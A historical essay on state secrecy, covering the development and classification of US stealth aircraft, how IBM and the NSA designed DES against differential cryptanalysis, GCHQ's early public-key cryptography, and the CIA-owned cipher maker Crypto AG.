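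In 1974 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to cut the range at which Soviet radars could detect American aircraft by a factor of ten. That meant cutting the aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000 (Westwick, 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*). A plane shrunk by that much would be the size of a gnat, but the designers had to get the same effect from one of roughly normal size.

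Stealth aircraft avoid radar detection mainly through their shape. A flat panel reflects radar much as a mirror reflects light, so a designer can tilt it to send the echo away from the radar. Special materials absorb some of the rest. Lockheed wrote a program, Echo 1, to predict a shape's echo. It could calculate in only two dimensions, so Lockheed's aircraft had flat facets instead of smooth curves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992). Lockheed's rival Northrop preferred curves and used them on an experimental plane called Tacit Blue, then on the B-2 bomber.

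Small parts could spoil a plane's stealth, and a spy who knew only the general principle would not have known how Lockheed dealt with them. Lockheed's F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, originally lowered its bombs on a sling before releasing them. Engineers then found that the sling could stay inside, which cut the plane's exposure to radar during an attack by a factor of five. The four airflow probes on its nose took about three years to design. Lockheed covered the openings for the plane's sensors with a steel mesh, fine enough to block radar but open enough to let infrared light through.

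### A theory that anyone could read

In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, published a method for calculating how objects with sharp edges scatter radio waves. Existing theory was incomplete at the edges, so Ufimtsev added the electrical currents that arise near an edge and die away with distance from it. The Soviet authorities did not classify his work, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971, according to Richelson (2013). Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works, later called Ufimtsev's work "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology".

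Rich may have overstated how much Lockheed's first design owed to Ufimtsev. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Echo 1 as a way of handling well-established formulas, and Westwick writes that Northrop's team in particular recognised the theory as a major breakthrough. Yet Northrop lost the contest to build the first stealth attack aircraft because its design compromised too much between radar and aerodynamic requirements, which suggests that understanding the theory well did not guarantee a good design.

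The Soviet military had the theory first but did little with it, and showed no interest when Ufimtsev's institute tried applying it to aeroplanes. This account appears in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) and comes mainly from Westwick's 2016 interviews with Ufimtsev. Ufimtsev is not a neutral witness, since his own work was neglected, but the CIA's findings from the 1980s fit his account. If his account is right, Soviet indifference gave the United States a head start that had nothing to do with American secrecy.

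### What the Pentagon hid, and for how long

The stealth programme began at Confidential, the lowest level of classification. Some of the research behind it was unclassified, including Northrop's work on using Ufimtsev's theory to make aircraft harder to detect. In 1976 the Pentagon turned the project into a special access program. Lockheed built two small prototypes, code-named Have Blue, which flew from 1977.

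Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the existence of stealth in August 1980. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold Brown's "Invisible" Aircraft* quotes him saying that the programme had stayed secure for three years. He said more people had recently learned about it, partly because Congress was debating new bombers, and that after several leaks a denial would no longer be believable. He added that the most sensitive details had not come out.

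The government kept individual aircraft secret for much longer. The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. The Pentagon told Britain, its closest ally, about the plane only in late 1985, and told the public in November 1988. The Air Force flew Tacit Blue 135 times between 1982 and 1985, but the public did not learn about it until 1996. The government also hid the B-2's outline for years, because an enemy could use it to estimate how visible the plane was to radar. Northrop rolled out the bomber itself in November 1988.

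Secrecy also kept the F-117 out of combat. In 1986 the Air Force nearly used it to bomb Libya, Richelson writes, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that it existed. The Pentagon could hold the plane back for a bigger war, a choice that Britain didn't have with Ultra. But President Reagan's science adviser remarked that "there's no deterrence in a black program", meaning that a weapon can't deter anyone while the government hides its existence.

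### What the Soviet Union knew

The Soviet Union already knew about the project when Brown's three years of good security began. Westwick writes that it had learned of stealth by 1975, within a year of the first studies, from American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*.

It seems to have done little with the news at first. In the CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984), analysts were certain that the Soviets had no stealth programme combining shaping with absorbent materials in the 1970s. They thought that the obvious American interest had probably prompted more intensive research in the early 1980s. From Soviet publications, they judged Soviet theory comparable to American theory, but they found Soviet absorbent materials inferior to the best American ones.

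The same analysts expected the Soviets to coat some existing aircraft and cruise missiles within the decade, cutting their frontal radar cross-section by a factor of ten. By the fourth-root rule, that would shorten the range at which radar could detect them by 44 percent. The Americans aimed to shorten it by 90 percent. The analysts also warned that a full Soviet programme could be well along before they noticed it, so "certain" seems too strong a word for their finding about the 1970s.

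The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985), a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, examined how well Soviet radars, fighters and missiles could cope with stealth aircraft, what new defences the Soviets might build, and whether they would develop stealth weapons themselves. The agencies apparently had trouble learning about their own country's aircraft. Richelson notes that a Top Secret drawing of a stealth aircraft's design features in the estimate came from *Aviation Week*, which had guessed the shape and got it badly wrong. The year before, the CIA had needed 25 new clearances before its staff could study stealth properly.

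By August 1988 CIA analysts had concluded that the Soviets probably had "a good understanding" of American stealth programmes and technology, according to a memo summary reprinted in Haines and Leggett's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (2001). They attributed this understanding to Soviet acquisitions of Western technology, Soviet research and close reading of the Western press. Bill Sweetman, a British-born journalist, accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. But the CIA analysts also thought that the special access rules had reduced the amount and quality of useful information in the press. Most of the articles they found repeated techniques already published in technical journals and books.

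Soviet strategists saw what stealth could do in a war without needing the engineering details. Westwick credits them with recognising, before the Americans did, that stealth and precision weapons together would overturn existing assumptions about how to fight.

The CIA memo suggested that a Soviet stealth programme might have reached the prototype stage. Two years earlier, an industry newsletter had reported that American satellites had spotted a suspected prototype on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted*. But no Soviet stealth aircraft entered service. The National Interest dates the first Russian stealth fighter prototype, built by Sukhoi, to 2009, 26 years after the F-117 became operational. That gap is a poor measure of how well American secrecy worked, because the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 stalled the research.

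### Rumours and false figures

Westwick reports that press estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 0.000001 to 5 square metres, a factor of five million. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so these estimates imply ranges that differ by a factor of 47. If a radar could detect the aircraft at 200 kilometres under the highest estimate, it could detect it only at about 4 kilometres under the lowest. Soviet planners could not have designed a defence using these estimates.

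Reporters themselves created much of the confusion. In 1988, CIA analysts observed that journalists often mixed facts with their own speculation, which probably helped to keep the programmes mysterious. Westwick adds that the CIA did not entirely mind the leaks.

The Pentagon may also have planted false figures. *Aviation Week* reported in 1986 that the Defense Department had deliberately misrepresented published technical data on several projects, including stealth, for more than two years. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* pointed out that such a scheme would deceive Congress and the American public as well as the Soviets, and four senators took the matter to a Senate committee. But guesswork alone could have produced the B-2 estimates. Either way, one genuine test report would have let Soviet analysts discard most of the false figures.

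### Spies and missing documents

In late 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop's plant in Pico Rivera, near Los Angeles, tried to sell such documents to the Soviets. He was deeply in debt and had tried to contact the Soviet embassy in Washington and the consulate in San Francisco. The FBI intercepted these attempts, apparently by electronic surveillance of the two buildings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Espionage*. The bureau then sent two Russian-speaking agents, posing as Soviet spies, to meet him.

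The FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004) describes the three meetings, all in hotels and motels around Los Angeles. On 12 December Cavanagh handed over manuals and blueprints he had carried out of the plant under his coat. On 18 December he brought more, and the agents paid him $25,000 and arrested him. He pleaded guilty the following March. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Engineer Gets Life Term in Plot to Spy for Soviets* (1985) reports that in May the judge gave him two concurrent life terms, harsher than the 99 years the government had recommended.

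The FBI caught Cavanagh because he had to contact the Soviets at buildings it was watching. Security at the plant had not stopped him from taking the documents, and ABC World News Tonight (1984) reported that the FBI was reviewing the plant's security after what seemed to be serious violations. An employee already working for Soviet intelligence, as Cairncross was when he arrived at Bletchley, would not have needed to call the embassy. Westwick writes that the Soviets had a vigorous programme to penetrate American aerospace firms, including the stealth contractors.

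In 2005 the FBI arrested a more senior insider, Noshir Gowadia, who had helped design the B-2 and is thought to have devised its propulsion system, which protects the bomber from heat-seeking missiles. The accusations against him included selling classified information to China (Threatpost, *Noshir Gowadia (Northrop Grumman)*). A jury convicted him in 2010.

Lockheed's records were so poor that a spy could have taken documents without anyone noticing. In 1986 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined a special access program at the company's plant in Burbank. The GAO's *Information Security* (1986) describes employees who signed forms certifying that they had witnessed the destruction of papers that still existed. Other documents had never entered the control system, so they could have disappeared without a trace. The auditors had agreed not to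 name the program, but the missing items reportedly included blueprints, photographs and films of the stealth fighter (Los Angeles Times, *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*). One employee lost his job for taking stealth blueprints home.

Lockheed then made a full inventory, which the GAO's *Information Security* (1987) reviews. By March 1987 the company had counted about 58,600 secret and top secret documents and found 4,343 discrepancies. It later reported resolving all but 586. The Pentagon's security representative at the plant put the unresolved number at 2,192. The difference was mainly due to 1,461 documents that Lockheed had counted as resolved because the people responsible believed they had destroyed them by accident.

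Lockheed looked after its ordinary classified documents better than those from its special access contracts. An outside Pentagon agency inspected the ordinary documents about every six months, but the Defense Department kept that agency's inspectors away from special access contracts, partly to limit the number of people with access. This restriction was meant to protect the most sensitive documents, but it made them easier to lose. The GAO's *Information Security* found that Northrop's document system for the stealth bomber gave accurate information, so the problem was not inevitable. Lockheed and the Pentagon knew of no case in which a missing document had reached an adversary, but Lockheed's records were so poor that they could easily have overlooked one.

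### Why blueprints might not have been enough

Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, claimed that the Soviets could not copy his SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they did not know how to cut, shape and weld titanium. Johnson was proud of his design, and nobody tested his claim. Westwick makes a similar but more detailed argument about stealth. The faceted panels of the F-117 and the complex curves of the B-2 required tolerances that aircraft factories had never achieved. Many of the absorbent materials, which a Lockheed shop-floor manager felt behaved more like living creatures than inert matter, changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity.

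The workers who learned to handle these materials had tacit knowledge, skill held by people and workshops that a document does not fully convey. Lockheed and Northrop kept designers and production staff in the same facility, so a machinist could tell a designer directly that nobody could build a certain part. A spy could have photographed the final drawing but would have missed most of those conversations. (Whether someone who stole an AI model's weights would need any comparable skill is a separate question.)

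Even American companies struggled without this experience. The Navy's A-12 stealth plane ran into serious trouble, and officials mainly blamed the difficulty of making and applying its advanced composite materials, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*. The two contractors had too little experience with these materials. They also seemed unwilling to share sensitive technology with each other, because they were competing for another aircraft contract. If two large American defence firms with Pentagon funding could not easily acquire the skills, a foreign factory working from stolen drawings would probably have done worse.

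Soviet industry had particular weaknesses here. In a 1986 overview in Haines and Leggett's collection, CIA analysts described Soviet weapons as simple, low-risk designs that semi-skilled workers could make on general-purpose machine tools, although the analysts saw a shift towards more complex designs. In another assessment that year, the CIA judged the best Soviet scientific computers to be at least 20 times slower than Western ones. American designers had needed powerful computers to calculate the radar echoes from possible aircraft shapes. But CIA analysts had often worried about Soviet technical progress, and in both assessments they expected Moscow to keep acquiring Western technology to make up for these weaknesses.

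Blueprints would still have saved a thief a lot of time. Lockheed first tried covering the F-117's sensor openings with gallium arsenide windows that cost $500,000 a sheet. After a technician accidentally broke one, Lockheed replaced them with steel mesh, which was much cheaper and worked better. Anyone with the final drawings could have started with the mesh. Alan Brown, the first F-117 programme manager, also insisted on a plane that ordinary aircraft technicians could build without "Swiss watchmakers".

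The Soviets could have benefited from stolen documents without copying the aircraft. A test report showing the directions from which an F-117 returned the strongest echo would have helped them decide where to put their radars. The skill of American machinists protected the United States against imitation, but not against this use of stolen documents.

Richelson notes that Russia eventually obtained the wreck of an F-117 that the United States lost over Yugoslavia in 1999. By then the F-117 had been in service for 16 years and its shape had been public for more than ten. It is unclear how much Russian engineers learned about the materials from the wreck, or how much it helped them build their own stealth fighter.

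### What the secrecy cost

Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. Collier puts the programme's total cost at $44.7 billion for a fleet that shrank to 20 aircraft. If the 15 percent applies to the whole programme, security accounted for about $5.8 billion of that, or roughly $290 million per bomber. The estimate leaves out work that suffered because people could not talk to each other. On the B-2, classification put a barrier between the design offices and the shop floor, which weakened the close contact that had helped the companies solve manufacturing problems.

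A high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months. Corona had needed only small teams, but the F-117 workforce grew from about 75 people to a few thousand. Lockheed put employees still waiting for clearance in a large workshop known as "the icebox", where they made parts that did not reveal what the aircraft was. Rich said the clearance problem "held us back". The F-117's development cost rose by 53 percent. The Air Force listed slow clearances among the programme's difficulties, along with inflation, a shortage of workers and long waits for materials.

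Secrecy also saved Lockheed time, because the company had few auditors to answer to. It built the first Have Blue prototype in 20 months and the first F-117 in 31. The Air Force monitored the F-117 with a team of six officers, which Brown called "delightful".

Congress liked this arrangement much less. According to Collier, only eight of its members knew about the stealth programmes. The 1986 article *What You Don't See Is What You Get* explains that the Pentagon classified even the budgets, so that nobody could infer from the spending when the aircraft would enter service. This reason had some merit, but the secrecy also meant that most members of Congress were voting for programmes whose cost they did not know. Senator John Glenn, a former military pilot, warned Weinberger that hiding the B-2's cost was eroding support for the bomber.

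In 1986 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee wrote to Weinberger asking for the most basic figures on the stealth bomber and a stealthy cruise missile. He released some of them. The defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 then required the Pentagon to disclose more about the B-2, while keeping certain technical features secret. The reporting rules that Congress imposed on the B-2 and other special access programs are still in force.

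## Differential cryptanalysis: what IBM and the NSA knew when they made the Data Encryption Standard

Differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, is a mathematical idea that one expert could probably explain to another in an afternoon, whereas a thief with the drawings of a stealth aircraft would still have needed a factory and skilled workers. IBM's researchers knew the method by 1974 and kept quiet about it after discussions with the NSA, and nobody published it until about 1990. Its results were public in the meantime, because IBM had used it to design the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government published in full.

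### How DES encrypts a block

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the cipher's designers, explains that a thief who tapped the line could otherwise record the message that authorised a payout and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM submitted its cipher to the National Bureau of Standards, which wanted one for the government's unclassified data and adopted it in 1977.

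DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and puts them through 16 rounds. In each round, it expands the right half from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some of the bits, then combines the result with 48 bits of the key using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It divides the output into eight groups of six bits and passes each group through its own substitution table, called an S-box, which returns four bits. DES then shuffles the resulting 32 bits, XORs them with the left half and swaps the halves.

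The S-boxes are the only part of DES that isn't linear. Without them, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of simple equations and solve them for the key. The Bureau printed every entry of the S-boxes but not IBM's reasons for choosing them. This is the first one:

| Middle four bits | Outer bits 00 | Outer bits 01 | Outer bits 10 | Outer bits 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
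| 0001 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| 0010 | 13 | 7 | 14 | 8 |
| 0011 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0100 | 2 | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| 0101 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 0110 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 0111 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| 1000 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 1001 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| 1010 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 1011 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| 1100 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 1101 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1111 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 13 |

The middle four bits of the input select the row, and the first and last bits select the column.

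### Following two messages instead of one

Differential cryptanalysis traces two messages through DES at once, because unknown key bits go into every S-box and soon stop an attacker who traces only one. Suppose the six bits heading for an S-box are *a* in one message and *b* in the other, and the key bits are *k*. The S-box receives *a* XOR *k* and *b* XOR *k*. The XOR of those two values is *a* XOR *b*, because the key cancels out. The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs differ without knowing either of them.

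The inputs 000100 and 110000, for example, differ by 110100. In the table above, 000100 leads to row 0010, column 00, where the entry is 13, or 1101 in binary. The input 110000 leads to row 1000, column 10, where the entry is 15, or 1111. The outputs differ by 0010.

There are 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100. If the S-box were perfectly even, each of the 16 possible output differences would come from two of these pairs. The real counts, from Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, are far from even:

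| Output difference | 0001 | 0010 | 0011 | 0100 | 0111 | 1000 | 1101 | 1111 | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (of 32) | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

So the attacker can expect a difference of 0010 a quarter of the time, and half of the possible differences never occur.

The same unevenness reveals key bits. In one of Biham and Shamir's examples, the attacker knows that the two values were 000001 and 110101 before DES added the key, and that the outputs differed by 1101. Only four pairs of inputs produce that output difference, which leaves eight possible values for the six key bits instead of 64. A second pair, 100001 and 010101, gave outputs that differed by 0011, which leaves six possible key values. Only two key values, 010111 and 100011, are on both lists. The attacker can determine which is right with another pair of messages that has a different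 input difference.

### Through sixteen rounds

In the full cipher, the attacker sees only the input and output, so they have to predict how the difference will travel through the rounds between. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found repeats every two rounds. In one round, the right halves of the two messages are identical, so the S-boxes always give identical outputs. In the next, the right halves differ in a few bits that go into the first three S-boxes. Since an S-box has 64 possible inputs but only 16 possible outputs, different inputs can give the same output. For this pattern, that happens in all three S-boxes at once with a probability of 14/64 × 8/64 × 10/64, or about 1 in 234, and the pattern can then repeat.

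The attack needs the pattern to hold for 13 rounds, six of which have the 1-in-234 chance. Together, those six rounds let only about one pair in 234⁶, or 160 trillion, follow the pattern to the end. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (1993), Biham and Shamir get past the first round without lowering these odds. They encrypt messages in groups chosen so that thousands of pairs in each group enter the second round with the right difference, whatever the key is.

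If a pair followed the pattern, its two ciphertexts must agree in 20 particular bits, so the attacker can discard nearly all the other pairs immediately. For each survivor, the attacker works out which keys could have produced the differences in the first round and the last two, much as in the example above, and tries each of those keys on a known message. The first pair that really followed the pattern yields the key.

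The attack requires about 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) blocks that the attacker has chosen. At eight bytes a block, that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,100 terabytes, which agrees with Coppersmith's figure of more than 10¹⁵ bytes. Courtois (2005) calculated that an attack on a single fixed key needs about two and a half times as many blocks on average.

The attacker also has to get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt all of them. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) mentions chips under development in 1987 that could encrypt 512,000 blocks a second. One such chip would have needed almost nine years to finish. It was more practical to collect a message or two and try every key on one's own computers.

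### What the designers knew

IBM's team called differential cryptanalysis the "T attack". The S-box rules that Coppersmith published in 1994 show how well they understood it. If two inputs differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. For any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference, a limit that the first S-box reaches in the table above. IBM also arranged the S-boxes to make the three-box pattern as unlikely as it could, and got it down to the same 1 in 234. The pattern that Biham and Shamir used was the weakest point in a defence that IBM had built against the same attack some 16 years earlier.

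The design rules made DES much harder to break. Biham and Shamir found that DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break, and that changing the order of the eight S-boxes could cut the number of chosen blocks needed from 2⁴⁷ to 2³⁸. Ciphers whose designers did not know the secret were much weaker. The eight-round version of FEAL, which its Japanese designers had described as better than DES in several respects, could be broken with about 128 chosen blocks. This supports the official reason for secrecy, which was that publishing the rules would reveal the attack and reduce the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

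The evidence that the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis first comes mainly from Walter Tuchman of IBM, who spoke at a workshop in September 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records his explanation that IBM learned, when it applied for permission to export the cipher, that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", and that the NSA asked IBM not to reveal them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gives a slightly different account, in which IBM had told critics that sensitive information came up while the NSA was testing the cipher. The committee also found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" in developing the S-boxes.

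Neither document mentions differential cryptanalysis. But Coppersmith says the secrecy was meant to protect this technique, so the NSA very probably knew about it already. It is unclear how long the NSA had known.

If IBM did work independently, its team, of whom Coppersmith names ten, had rediscovered the NSA's secret by 1974, within a few years of starting to design ciphers. The NSA kept the secret because the team worked for an American company that needed export approval and agreed to say nothing, an arrangement the NSA could not have made with an institute in Moscow.

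### The trapdoor suspicion

The Bureau held two workshops on DES in 1976. In August, engineers argued about the cost of building a machine that could try every key. The 42 people who discussed the mathematics in September included Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford, who had recently proposed public-key cryptography without knowing that GCHQ had already secretly discovered it.

Some critics suspected that the unexplained S-boxes hid a trapdoor, a weakness that only the NSA could use. John Scantlin of Lexar, a company that wanted to use DES for large money transfers, said that "the more we carry forward our own analysis, the more uneasy we become". David Kahn, who wrote *The Codebreakers*, asked why IBM had not chosen the S-boxes at random. Tuchman replied that IBM's method made the cipher stronger and that 17 man-years of analysis had found no shortcut. A participant from Bell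 Labs still wanted random S-boxes.

Tuchman was right about the S-boxes, and random ones would have ruined the cipher. But outsiders could not check this, and at the NSA's request IBM would not describe even the attacks that had failed. Robert Morris, also of Bell Labs, guessed correctly that well-designed S-boxes must be better than random ones, but he was "shocked" at the refusal to discuss them.

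Hellman also complained that the NSA had set the key length and that 56 bits was too short. The Senate committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. The critics were eventually proved right about the key length, although the part of the design that had looked suspicious was one of its strengths. *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000) describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours in 1998 by trying one key after another. The key length that finished DES had been public from the start.

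### Clues in a public report

Lexar wrote a paper analysing the S-boxes. The NSA sent comments on it in June 1977, and Branstad and colleagues printed them that September. Lexar had noticed that changing any one input bit changed at least two output bits, and that flipping the middle two input bits together (001100) was the only multi-bit change that always did the same. The NSA wrote "S-box design criterion" beside both observations.

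Anyone who read this government report could therefore have learned that the designers cared about how particular changes to an S-box's input affected its output, which is close to the central idea of the attack. Nobody is known to have made the connection for more than ten years. Readers could see from the S-boxes which patterns IBM had avoided, but not how an attacker could have used them. Lexar could not tell what the patterns were for. In a passage that Schneier quotes, it said that some were surely put there to strengthen the cipher and that others seemed to weaken it. It also warned that people easily see structure in random data.

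### Why nobody published it until 1990

Very few people could have made the connection. In an informal search before the 1976 workshop, the Bureau found fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA, about 35 of them at universities. The field had no professional society and only elementary textbooks.

Few people knew the secret, and it was short enough to keep in their heads. That also meant a former employee could have given it away in a few sentences. IBM's staff and consultants evidently didn't. Coppersmith doesn't say in his account what penalties they faced or whether anyone was tempted.

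Using the secret also exposed very little. Unlike the British commanders who acted on Ultra, IBM used its knowledge only once, to choose the S-boxes, which then protected DES without further action. If the NSA also used the attack to break foreign ciphers, their users would have had little chance of finding out how it read their messages.

DES helped end the secrecy by giving outsiders a serious cipher to study. Landau credits it with helping to create a community of public cryptographers, and Schneier (2004) says in *The Legacy of DES* that the first academics in the field began their careers by trying to break DES or understand its design.

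By the late 1980s several researchers were approaching the same idea. Coppersmith traces part of it to Bert den Boer's attack on a four-round version of FEAL in 1988. In 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES but did not explain the method. Sean Murphy published a differential attack on FEAL in 1990. At a conference that year, Biham and Shamir presented *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, which described an attack that could break DES with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key. They extended the attack to all 16 rounds in 1992.

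Coppersmith then told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis all along. By their account, the IBM team had kept silent for 18 years. Biham and Shamir asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES that the team had known, and Coppersmith refused to say.

### Whether Soviet cryptographers knew

The 16 years from 1974 to 1990 show how long the secret lasted against university and company researchers. These accounts contain no sign that anyone stole it from IBM or the NSA, or that anyone tried. Coppersmith writes that the United States had an advantage over other countries but offers no evidence of what those countries knew, and the Senate committee's summary doesn't discuss it.

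Soviet cryptographers could study the same published S-boxes, and could have read the NSA's comments on them. They also had a strong reason to look for such attacks, because their own government's ciphers might have been vulnerable. If they found differential cryptanalysis, they would presumably have kept it secret too, so the lack of a Soviet publication doesn't show that they missed it. The S-boxes in Soviet ciphers designed before 1990 would be better evidence. If those S-boxes resist the attack much better than random ones do, their designers probably knew about it, though this wouldn't show whether they stole the idea or worked it out themselves.

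DES is therefore a weak test of the claim that a determined state can steal any secret. It gives better evidence about independent rediscovery, since IBM and then several academics found differential cryptanalysis on their own.

### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which DES resisted less well. The attacker looks for places where an S-box behaves almost like a linear function. In an unbiased S-box, the XOR of all four output bits would equal the second input bit for 32 of the 64 possible inputs. In DES's fifth S-box the two are equal for only 12, so an attacker who guesses that they differ will be right 81 percent of the time.

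Matsui linked such biases across the rounds to obtain equations that reveal sums of key bits slightly more often than chance. By Landau's account, the attack needs about 2⁴³ blocks, a sixteenth as many as the differential attack. That is still about 70 terabytes, a huge amount of data to collect from a real target. But the attacker only needs to know what the blocks contain, and doesn't have to trick the target into encrypting chosen ones. In 1994, this method broke a DES message in 50 days on twelve workstations.

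IBM's rule against this kind of weakness covered only single output bits, none of which could be close to a linear function of the input bits. The bias in the fifth S-box appears only when all four output bits are combined, and Coppersmith could not recall any rule about combinations. The NSA commented in 1977 that the S-boxes were not even "almost" affine (linear apart from a constant). That may have been true of each table as a whole, but the NSA either missed the bias that Matsui later used or did not mention it.

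Landau concludes that the designers had not anticipated linear cryptanalysis. It seems more likely that the NSA had missed it too than that it knew and kept quiet. The NSA let IBM protect DES against differential cryptanalysis, at some risk of exposing that secret, and a slightly stricter rule about the S-boxes to resist linear cryptanalysis would have revealed little more. Still, the NSA might have known about the attack and let IBM go ahead anyway, since DES was meant only for unclassified data. Coppersmith's refusal to discuss other attacks is consistent with that.

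Schneier inferred from the S-boxes that the NSA of the 1970s was two decades ahead of everyone else. It was probably at least 16 years ahead of academic researchers on differential cryptanalysis. But if it did not know about linear cryptanalysis, it had no lead on that attack, which outsiders found only about three years after they published differential cryptanalysis. The NSA's secrecy preserved its lead but also kept out the people most likely to notice what it had missed.

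## Other cryptographic knowledge held in secret, from GCHQ to 2026

Academics eventually worked out differential cryptanalysis for themselves, so nobody had to steal it from IBM or the NSA. Academics also independently discovered public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had kept secret for a much shorter time.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange enciphered messages first had to share a secret key, and governments spent heavily to deliver keys safely. James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, wondered whether this was necessary. He had read a wartime American report on a telephone system in which the listener added noise to the line and then subtracted it from what came through. An eavesdropper heard only noise, although the caller knew no secret. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a paper showing that a cipher could in principle work the same way, but he had no practical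 method.

Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist, joined GCHQ in September 1973 and solved the problem within weeks. In his scheme, the receiver chooses two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 33, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 again and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out the 7. Nobody has published a practical way to recover primes hundreds of digits long from their product.

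In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson came up with a different method, which lets two people build a shared key by exchanging numbers in the open. GCHQ made little use of any of this, partly because the arithmetic was slow on the computers of the time.

Diffie and Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976. The next year three researchers at MIT, including Adi Shamir, published a more general version of Cocks's method, known as RSA. GCHQ had been ahead by about two years on Williamson's method and less than four on Cocks's, but it didn't acknowledge the work until December 1997, weeks after Ellis died. For the last twenty years, the secrecy protected little except the fact that GCHQ had discovered the methods first. The KGB had an agent in GCHQ for much of the 1970s, the linguist Geoffrey Prime. No published evidence suggests that he saw this work, and after 1977 the KGB could read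 both methods in a library.

The NSA worried that outsiders would rediscover its secrets. The cr.yp.to blog's *Surreptitious surveillance* (2025) quotes a 1979 speech in which the agency's director warned of a "clear risk" that American scholars would duplicate some of its codebreaking successes. Foreign targets would then improve their ciphers. An internal NSA history describes the aim as "to slow the rate of academic understanding". One employee had written to the IEEE, which publishes engineering journals, as part of an effort to use arms-export rules against cryptographic papers. This caused a public row, and by 1978 the agency knew that censoring research this way would violate the First Amendment.

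The director turned to persuasion, with some success. According to the internal history, Hellman came to accept the agency's concerns and applied to it for research money. But the NSA had no such influence over researchers abroad.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company based in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it. Because the secret was a fraud, no mathematician could make it worthless by discovering it independently. Most of the details come from internal CIA and BND histories that *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported on in February 2020.

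The company's electronic machines turned a short secret key into a long stream of seemingly random characters and mixed that stream with the message. A machine with the same key produced the same stream and used it to recover the message. The NSA influenced the designs so that the stream still looked random but was easier to predict than it should have been. Messages still decrypted correctly, and a customer who opened the machine would have found no hidden transmitter.

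In a hypothetical example, a computer that tries a billion keys a second would need about 40 trillion years to try every possible 100-bit key. If a hidden flaw left only 40 bits to guess, the same computer would need 18 minutes.

Most of the staff did not know who owned the company, but some engineers noticed that the machines were weaker than they should have been. Mengia Caflisch joined in 1978, although the NSA worried that she was so bright she would find out. She helped design a stronger algorithm, and some machines shipped with it before managers stopped production.

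The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, because they suspected its links to the West. The governments that did buy had several warnings. During the Falklands War in 1982, a former Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons that Britain had been reading Argentina's diplomatic messages. Crypto AG sent an expert to Buenos Aires, who blamed an outdated voice scrambler and vouched for the main machines, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

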